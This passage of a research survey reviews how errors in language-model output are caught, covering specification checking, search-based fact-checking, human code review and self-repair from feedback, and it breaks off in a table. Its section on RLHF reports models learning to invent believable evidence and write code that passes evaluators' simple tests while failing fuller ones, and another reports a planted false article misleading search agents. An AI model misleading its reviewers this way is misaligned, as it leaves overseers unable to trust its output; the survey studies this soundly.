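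### How often models write the wrong specification

A model can translate a user's request into a formal specification, and a program can then check the code against it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* extends the terms sound and complete to specifications. A specification is sound if it allows only outputs the user wants, and complete if it allows all of them. A sound checker can still pass wrong programs if the specification it enforces is unsound.

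One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications. Five were correct, but eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so choosing the most common specification would select a wrong one. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1 (counting from 0). A faulty program that stops searching too early returns −1, and the wrong specification accepts it.

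Errors of this kind are common. An earlier study cited by the same paper tested Python contracts (conditions on a program's inputs and outputs) that GPT-5 had written. Among the contracts that raised no false alarms on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty program in the test.

The researchers tried to filter out wrong specifications by having a model write them in two formal languages:

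1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard logical language.
2. A program cuts these into fragments and uses the fragments as the building blocks of two new languages. It chooses the cuts so that each of the ten has a different structure in each language.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver, a program that answers logical questions, compares them. The system accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

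The table compares this method with accepting everything in a valid format, taking the most common specification, and using a "round trip". The round trip translates a specification into English and back, and accepts it if its meaning hasn't changed. A specification counted as correct if it allowed the right outputs in all the tests and rejected every faulty program.

| Accepted specifications that were correct (%) | Valid format only | Most common | Round trip | Two languages |
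|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 18.3 | 35.6 | 23.8 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 34.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 41.8 | 62.7 | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 8.6 | 26.4 | 10.8 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 19.5 | 43.7 | 32.6 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 28.1 | 57.9 | 41.1 | 63.9 |

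In every case, most of the specifications that passed the format check alone were counted as wrong, though some may have been right, because a specification also failed if the solver ran out of time on a test. Using two languages gave the best results in five of the six cases, but 31% to 57% of the accepted specifications were still not confirmed as correct.

The two-language method also accepted a specification for only 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks, while choosing the most common specification by vote gave an answer for 73.3%. The models' initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39.2% of tasks, so the vote must have accepted a wrong one for at least a third of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the two-language method accepted specifications for 8.8% of tasks, or about 15 per model.

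The researchers compared pairs of wrong specifications to test whether changing the language makes errors differ. On HumanEval+, 25.23% of pairs in one language had exactly the same meaning, compared with 21.88% of pairs across the two languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10.07% and 5.72%. Changing the language therefore removed about 13% of the shared errors on HumanEval+ and 43% on LiveCodeBench. The small effect on HumanEval+ suggests that much of the method's advantage there came from something else, perhaps the fragments, which may have helped the models write correct specifications.

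Both languages are built from the same ten attempts, so a misunderstanding shared by all ten can remain in both. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the initial attempts had been correct.

Sometimes the request is unclear. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the expected answer is not specified for when the word is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required "false" for an empty word, while all ten in the other language required "true". Each set looked convincing on its own, and only comparing them revealed that the user needed to decide which answer they wanted.

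## How far search and other tools expose errors

A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, but most tools, such as search engines, databases and calculators, only return information. The model then has to decide whether that information contradicts its answer. These tools can supply facts that the model lacks, but the check can fail if the model doesn't use the tool, the search misses the evidence, the source is wrong, or the model misreads the source.

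### Answering first and searching afterwards

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built an early revision loop around a search engine:

1. The model answers a question from memory, reasoning step by step.
2. It checks whether the answer is plausible, for example whether it is a name if the question asks for one.
3. It searches for the question and for its own answer. Each search returns up to 400 characters from the top page, and the model can search up to seven times.
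4. It writes a critique based on the results and, if necessary, a new answer.
5. The loop runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer no longer changes.

In one example, the model named Darryl Keen as the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, England. Searching for the question didn't turn up a name, but searching for the model's answer showed that Keen had left in July 2021. Another search found his successor, Alex Woodman, and the model corrected its answer. The answer key was out of date and still gave Keen.

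The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 500 questions from each of three datasets. In the version without search, the model made up its own "evidence" in place of search results.

| Right answers (%) | From memory | Memory, then revision without search | Memory, then revision with search | Search while answering | Search while answering, then revision with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
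| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 75.5 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 37.9 |

Revision added 2.2 to 10.2 percentage points with search and at most 3.4 without it, so most of the gain came from the search results.

That doesn't yet show that revision was useful because, as Kamoi and colleagues object, a fair comparison would give the first answer access to search too. The last two columns do this. On HotpotQA, searching from the start did almost as well as revising with search, and revising afterwards added nothing. On AmbigNQ, searching from the start barely helped, but revision then added 8.4 points. On TriviaQA, revision added 11.8 points, but most of that made up for the drop caused by the first search.

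One advantage of searching after drafting an answer is that the draft gives the model something specific to look up, as Keen's name did. Kamoi and colleagues also recognise this advantage.

### Looking up each claim

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. *RARR* (2022) introduced a system that writes questions about a finished text, searches for the answers, and edits the parts that the evidence contradicts. After the edits, the evidence supported up to 13 percentage points more of the text, though only 10–20% of the text had changed. The system used search only to revise the text, not to write it, so the fairness objection fully applies.

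SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits an answer into individual facts and rewrites each to make sense alone. It then drops the irrelevant ones, runs several Google searches for each of the rest, and has a model judge whether the results support the fact.

In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a research agent wrote that in February 2024 the UK's competition regulator accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation. The sentence makes two claims, one about the commitments and one about the closure. The agent cited the regulator's page on the case, where the timetable gives 3 November for both events. Both claims are wrong, but only about the date. If the splitting step had dropped the date and produced "the regulator accepted commitments from Amazon", that claim would have passed.

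A fact-checking tool can also drop claims before checking them. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports a test of SAFE's first steps on five texts, in which SAFE dropped 11% of 211 claims. More than half of the dropped claims were relevant.

Later systems mostly try to make the process cheaper. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, which trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass, using evidence collected beforehand. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, reuses evidence, and skips the search when the model is confident. Skipping searches saves money, but the model's most confident claims, including any that are wrong, then get only a self-check.

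### When the model does not search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 questions on well-known facts and 200 on news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions, though it answered 38 of those correctly. It declined to answer 90 of the other 152, so it often seemed to recognise that it lacked the information but still didn't look it up.

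The comparison is not quite fair, because Mistral's instructions discouraged unnecessary searches and GPT-5 mini never received that instruction. GPT-5 mini and Grok scored markedly worse on news questions that lacked a cue such as a year or the word "recent". If a question has no such cue, a model may therefore give an outdated answer without ever searching.

Small models can also fail by not searching at all. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote that it needed to search for the director of the film *The Great Silence*, but then answered from memory, naming Sergio Leone instead of Sergio Corbucci.

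Training models to search every time would fix this, but *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that although search improved accuracy on answerable questions, it made models worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones.

### When the search misses the evidence

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE and VeriScore judge claims from short search snippets. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the researchers adapted for fact-checking. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, retrieves full documents, and asks follow-up questions about each one. The false acceptance rates below are estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

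| Checker | Model | Supported claims rejected (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 59 | about 20 |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 63 | about 23 |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 1 | about 78 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 12 | about 24 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 8 | about 20 |

SAFE and VeriScore rejected most of the supported claims, largely because they tend to label a claim unsupported when the search finds nothing useful. Evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper, so a snippet won't show it. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake of accepting sources that were merely on the same topic.

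The comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval because experts revised the answer key after seeing the verdicts of several checkers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. SAFE was also designed for simpler facts.

Some apparent false alarms identify real errors or ambiguities. For *NewsBench* (2026), a fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims from AI news reports that experts had marked true but an AI judge had called false. In 60% of cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

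A failed search does the most harm when the model treats it as evidence against its answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models abandoning correct answers they had recalled from memory because a search returned nothing. Declining to answer is safer when the model has no good answer of its own. *IRB* (2026) found that leading models often declined when the search had missed the relevant documents.

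### When the source is wrong

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds, totaling 15,476 articles, so that models could not answer from memory. When they placed one convincing false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%.

The models could have found the mistake, because several independent articles supported the truth and usually only one supported the falsehood. But GPT-5 hardly searched more, averaging 6.61 tool calls, up from 6.45, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the group was small.

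This test was close to a worst case, because a false article was written for each question and placed where the model would see it first. The models are also more than a year old and weren't told to compare sources. The result shows that access to the right evidence may not be enough, but it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary searches mislead current models.

If all the sources are wrong, comparing them won't help. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5-mini's score on one benchmark fell from 82.2 to 36.5 when misinformation replaced the accurate passages it had retrieved.

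### When the model misreads the source

Research agents search the web and write reports with citations, and these show how well models use what they find. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations of 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

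The share of supported claims fell with more searching, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A model judged whether the citations supported the claims, and a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, even if the agent didn't intend that. Results on other tests are much better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations.

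A claim can be true even when its citation is bad. One agent in that benchmark correctly reported that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed.

Models do much better when they only have to compare a claim with a page they have been given. The system in *AtomCite* (2026) caught 97.3–98.6% of confirmed citation errors, and every error it missed was a claim that the page partly supported. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a system that checks medical answers against official guidelines. An expert review suggested that about 3.2% of the claims the system accepted were wrong. The five errors in the review were all near misses, which can still matter to a patient. One was a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

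### When a tool fails silently

A tool can also return a wrong result with no error message. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's answers, which had a wrong digit, magnitude or sign. Models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

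Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six newer models on longer tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In runs with an inserted fault, one tool call either failed with an error message or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60%. Models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without an inserted fault, partly because the test environments produced some errors themselves. The wrong values therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

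Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than similar models without reasoning training. Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, but this made no difference. The warning may have worked for the calculator because a model can redo a multiplication. It can't recalculate a share price, so it would need a second source.

Automatic checks on tool outputs have a similar limit. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured data, but only 6 of 27 faults that put a wrong value inside plausible text.

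### How much the model still has to judge

Search works best for finding errors in names, dates, numbers and other specific facts that a reliable source states directly. It is less useful for finding faulty reasoning. Gou and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's errors on HotpotQA before and after revision with search. The share due to false or misread facts fell from 36% to 7%, while the share due to faulty reasoning rose from 5% to 10%. Checking each claim also can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to look up.

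Another 10% of the remaining errors were right answers that revision had made wrong. In one case, the model correctly answered that the Tennessee Volunteers' football conference is based in Birmingham, Alabama. The search confirmed this, but the model then misinterpreted the question and rejected its answer.

How much the model has to judge for itself depends on the tool. With a working calculator, it only has to enter the right expression and compare two numbers. With a page it has been given, it has to compare two texts. On the open web, it also has to choose what to search for, which sources to trust and when to stop. *DeepFact* shows how much these choices matter. Checkers using the same model, GPT-4.1, accepted between about 20% and 78% of unsupported claims.

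## How reliably people find errors in model output

Tests, proof checkers and searches compare an answer with an expected output, a rule or a source, but people have to decide whether that was the right thing to compare it with. People also look for errors themselves by reading the answer or trying it out. They are the final authority on what they wanted, but they often fail to notice when an answer doesn't match it.

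### The authority on what the user wanted

Suppose two programmers send the same request for a median function. One wants an error message for an empty list, because an empty list means something went wrong earlier. The other wants the function to return nothing, so that a report on hundreds of files doesn't stop halfway. An automatic check that uses only the request must either pass or fail a given program in both cases, so it will be wrong for one of them. With more context, such as the surrounding code, a model can make a better guess, but only the programmer can confirm it.

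Users are the authority on what they intended, but they can be wrong about facts. A user who says that the median of 1, 2 and 9 is 4 is mistaken, and the complaint could lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

A person could also approve a few short checks that state what a program should do, and leave the program itself to a computer. This works only if people can tell right checks from wrong ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short, correct functions, each paired with an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the output breaks some condition. The programmers judged whether each assertion described its function correctly.

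A model wrote an assertion for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compares only numbers with different values. For the list 2, 2, the function correctly returns "true", but the assertion has no pair to compare and raises an error.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgements of both. If half of all assertions were incorrect, only 59% of the accepted ones would be correct. Explanations in plain language didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, but still made programmers more confident than no explanation did.

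The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably write fewer wrong ones. The programmers were also judging someone else's function and might have done better with one they had requested themselves. Still, a person's approval of a check is weak evidence that it matches what they meant.

### How many bugs reviewers find

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted defects. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the defects. Developers who started with a GPT-4 review also found a median of 50%, even though that review already contained 42% of the defects on average. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, so the review seems to have replaced their own search.

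In a third version, the supplied review listed every planted defect, and developers usually kept all of those comments. People may recognise a real defect more easily than they can find one, but these developers kept most comments of any kind, so they may have just trusted the review.

OpenAI's CriticGPT was one of the first models trained specifically to help human reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with contractors of the kind who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

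The models also raised more false alarms and trivial objections. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors mainly helped by removing its mistakes.

CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without criticism, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much the criticism helped people, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and its arguments may have swayed some raters.

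Models have since become much better at reviewing short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models accepted only about 1% of programs with a planted bug. If 10 of 100 programs had bugs, the models would reject nearly all 10, along with about three correct programs. They would reject about five correct programs if they also had to explain the problem and suggest a fix.

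Errors are harder to find in real software projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) measures how well review agents find bugs that people had already discovered. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before a change was merged, and 64.2% of those that people missed at that stage and discovered later. Neither figure includes bugs that nobody has discovered.

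*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by the agents working under the team leader. These figures may understate what the scientist could have found, because other agents could have caught many errors first. The agents often found faults by examining code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense, so people can also catch a different kind of error than agents do.

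### Defects that pass the visible checks

Reviewers in an experiment usually know to look for errors, whereas someone using a coding agent mostly sees finished work that appears to run. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six small Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them despite a defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

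Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had only run generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

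Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that participants would have caught more defects by reviewing more slowly.

After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, perhaps because they had learned that passing the checks was not enough or because they had more practice. A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

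### When experts disagree about the right answer

The studies of planted bugs had a known correct result, but the answer key for hard questions is itself a human judgement. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. It estimates that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set, even after doubtful questions had been removed or revised. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%.

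A later audit found many more problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check every question. They approved 668 unchanged (27%), revised 1,143 (46%), and could not settle the remaining 689 (28%). Some of the revised questions had unclear wording or a faulty explanation rather than a wrong answer.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Part of this gain may be circular, because the auditors used models' answers to help find and correct faulty questions. In a smaller review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a wrong or physically impossible answer in 16 of 99 physics questions, close to the makers' own estimate.

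Many disputed questions have more than one good answer. For example, the answer to one HLE question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key is based on 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

Ambiguity also seems to be the main problem in medicine. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined 445 medical questions on which leading models disagreed, and a second reviewer defended the published answer key. Of the 60 objections to the key that survived, six concerned wrong or outdated answers, and the other 54 concerned questions that were ambiguous or had an equally good alternative answer.

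The same audit included 94 questions that all 12 models had got wrong according to the answer key, with at least eight giving the same answer. The auditors upheld objections to the key for 59 of them. Either the key was wrong or the auditing model made the same mistake as the other models. Only clinicians can settle this, and the researchers have released the questions for them to review.

### How rater agreement limits a judge's score

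Errors in the key limit how well anyone can score against it. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with true accuracy a, and the key is wrong on a share e of them. If their errors are independent, the judge matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the key scores 100%. A high score can therefore mean that the judge is accurate or that it reproduces the raters' errors.

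People disagree much more when they rate quality. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared each human rater with the rounded average of the others on six sets of texts, such as essays and chatbot replies. Across the sets, a rater matched that average exactly in only 51.4% to 72.6% of cases. On the essays, the best automatic judge scored 51.0%, almost the same as the human raters' 51.4%.

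An automatic judge can score higher than the human raters. On one set of long answers, the best judge scored 71.7% and the raters 55.4%. An average of several ratings is less erratic than any single rating, so a judge can match the average more closely than one rater can. A high score may also come from something other than good judgement, since a rule based only on whether an answer came from ChatGPT or a Reddit user scored 68.1% on the same set.

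### When training rewards approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people approve of. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, a model can earn more reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens even when nobody tries to make the model deceptive:

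1. They started with two small models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.
2. They trained the first model with a reward that imitated human judgement. One version used people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers.
3. The second model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests.
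4. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, which they could also run.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after (%) | 42.9, 58.5 | 40.8, 48.2 | 31.3, 45.7 |
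| False acceptances, before and after (%) | 41.0, 65.1 | 46.7, 70.2 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Approval rose, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, people's verdicts on the questions became less accurate than guessing. The false acceptance rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved can't explain their increase.

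The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had an error that was easier to spot.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

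The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The reward for programs was also only a stand-in for human approval. Two more recent studies support part of the argument that training on approval makes models more misleading. Kaufman and colleagues found that poor explanations can raise confidence, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people confidently accept plausible programs with hidden defects. Neither study compared models before and after training, so they don't show whether training on approval has this effect on current models.

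### More work than reviewers can read

Models can now produce code faster than people can review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Proposed changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

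| Share of changes (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

Most of the reviewers' extra work consisted of approvals without comment, though they may still have read those changes carefully. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. But reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects.

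In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied AI-generated changes to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found that most of these changes received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place.

Reviewing AI-written code may take people more work than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

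People who distrust AI output don't necessarily check it differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they reported largely the same checks for both. Trust may grow with use. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they checked less after a run of good results.

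False alarms use up the same limited attention. OpenAI therefore wants its code reviewer to report the findings with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an unreported bug would later take up 60 minutes of a developer's time, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A report is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. The threshold is lower for a security hole and higher for a spelling mistake in a comment.

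### Where human feedback is strongest

Human feedback is most reliable when the reader knows what they want, knows the subject, and has an output short enough to check in full. A doctor checking one dose for a patient meets all three conditions, but may meet none when approving a 40-page report on an unfamiliar disease, and can then easily mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

A reviewer's expertise includes knowing the particular project. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports an experiment at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred to start from a model's review, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

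How people check a model's output also affects whether they find errors. Running a program on a new, difficult input can expose a defect that rereading the model's explanation would not. Reviewers who write down their own concerns before seeing a model's comments are less likely to check only the parts the model commented on.

Better selection of what to review can greatly reduce how much people have to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

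## Whether models can use the feedback they get

An accurate error report helps only if the model can turn it into a better answer. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the hard part was producing reliable feedback, not using it. Later experiments support this for the strongest models on some tasks, but many other models fail even with correct and complete feedback.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* points out that feedback can have no effect either because it contained nothing useful or because the model failed to use it, and that an experiment that only varies the feedback to one model can't separate these two causes. The conclusions a comparison can support therefore depend heavily on what it holds fixed.

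### Different feedback on the same code

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared model-written and human feedback on faulty programs. According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, they concluded that feedback quality limits self-repair. Human comments are expensive and hard to reproduce, so later benchmarks mostly simulate them.

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models the same 572 faulty Python programs and let them revise each one once. The task description, prompt and settings stayed the same, and only the feedback changed. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, wrote two kinds of comment, one with access to the correct program and one without it.

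| Programs repaired (%) | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of feedback combined | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| Comments, correct program in view | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Test results | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| Linter report | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Comments, correct program not in view | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 | 48.8 |

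GPT-4o-mini wrote comments both with and without seeing the correct program, so the gap of 14.1 percentage points between the two kinds comes from seeing that program. Comments written without it did worse than a bare statement that the code was wrong. In one case, a program passed one argument too many to a function. The failed test's error message showed the mismatch, and the model revising the code removed the extra argument. When given the comments written without the correct program, which suggested several other changes, it added error handling but left the extra argument in place.

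GPT-4o-mini was weaker than most of the models that received its feedback, so a better reviewer might have done less harm. The test results also had an advantage as feedback, because the same tests decided whether a repair was correct. Every program started out wrong, so the experiment measures how often models correct errors but not how often they break correct programs.

In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had each model write its own program for each of 1,140 Python problems and then revise it up to ten times. They tested nine combinations of feedback. GPT-4o played both a novice, who mostly restated the error messages, and an expert, who had seen the correct program. An earlier benchmark, MINT, had used GPT-4 to simulate human comments but covered only three of the nine combinations.

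| Problems solved (%) | First program | All tests | All tests, novice comments | Expert comments | All tests, expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.0 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

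GPT-4 made good use of raw test results, while DeepSeek-Coder gained only 2.3 points from them and another 10.7 when the simulated novice put them into words. The novice added little information, so DeepSeek-Coder seems to have had trouble interpreting the raw results. More feedback could also lower performance. Qwen1.5 32B solved 75.9% of the problems with expert comments alone, but 57.1% when it also received the test results. Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle with complex feedback.

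The high scores with expert comments should be discounted somewhat. Han and colleagues checked that the comments did not leak the correct code, but a precise description of the fix leaves the model little to work out. A problem also counted as solved if any version of the program was correct, so a model was not penalized for breaking a correct program later.

Training a model to use one kind of feedback may not help it use others. ReflectionCoder 6.7B, a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on test results with novice-style comments, solved 50.4% of the problems when given that combination, compared with 48.2% for the original. When given only expert comments, it solved 79.1%, compared with 82.8% for the original.

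These simulated experts also can't replace evidence about people. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication of FeedbackEval, describes a version of the benchmark in which GPT-4o-mini generated the "human feedback".

### Telling a model what to look for

Programming tasks usually have a clear definition of success. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and maths. Each problem had a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. Models could revise up to four times, either without feedback or after being told which criteria their last answer had failed. In a third setting, two of the models saw the whole checklist but had to work out which criteria they had missed.

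| Answers that met every criterion (%) | First answer | No feedback | Whole checklist | Failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |
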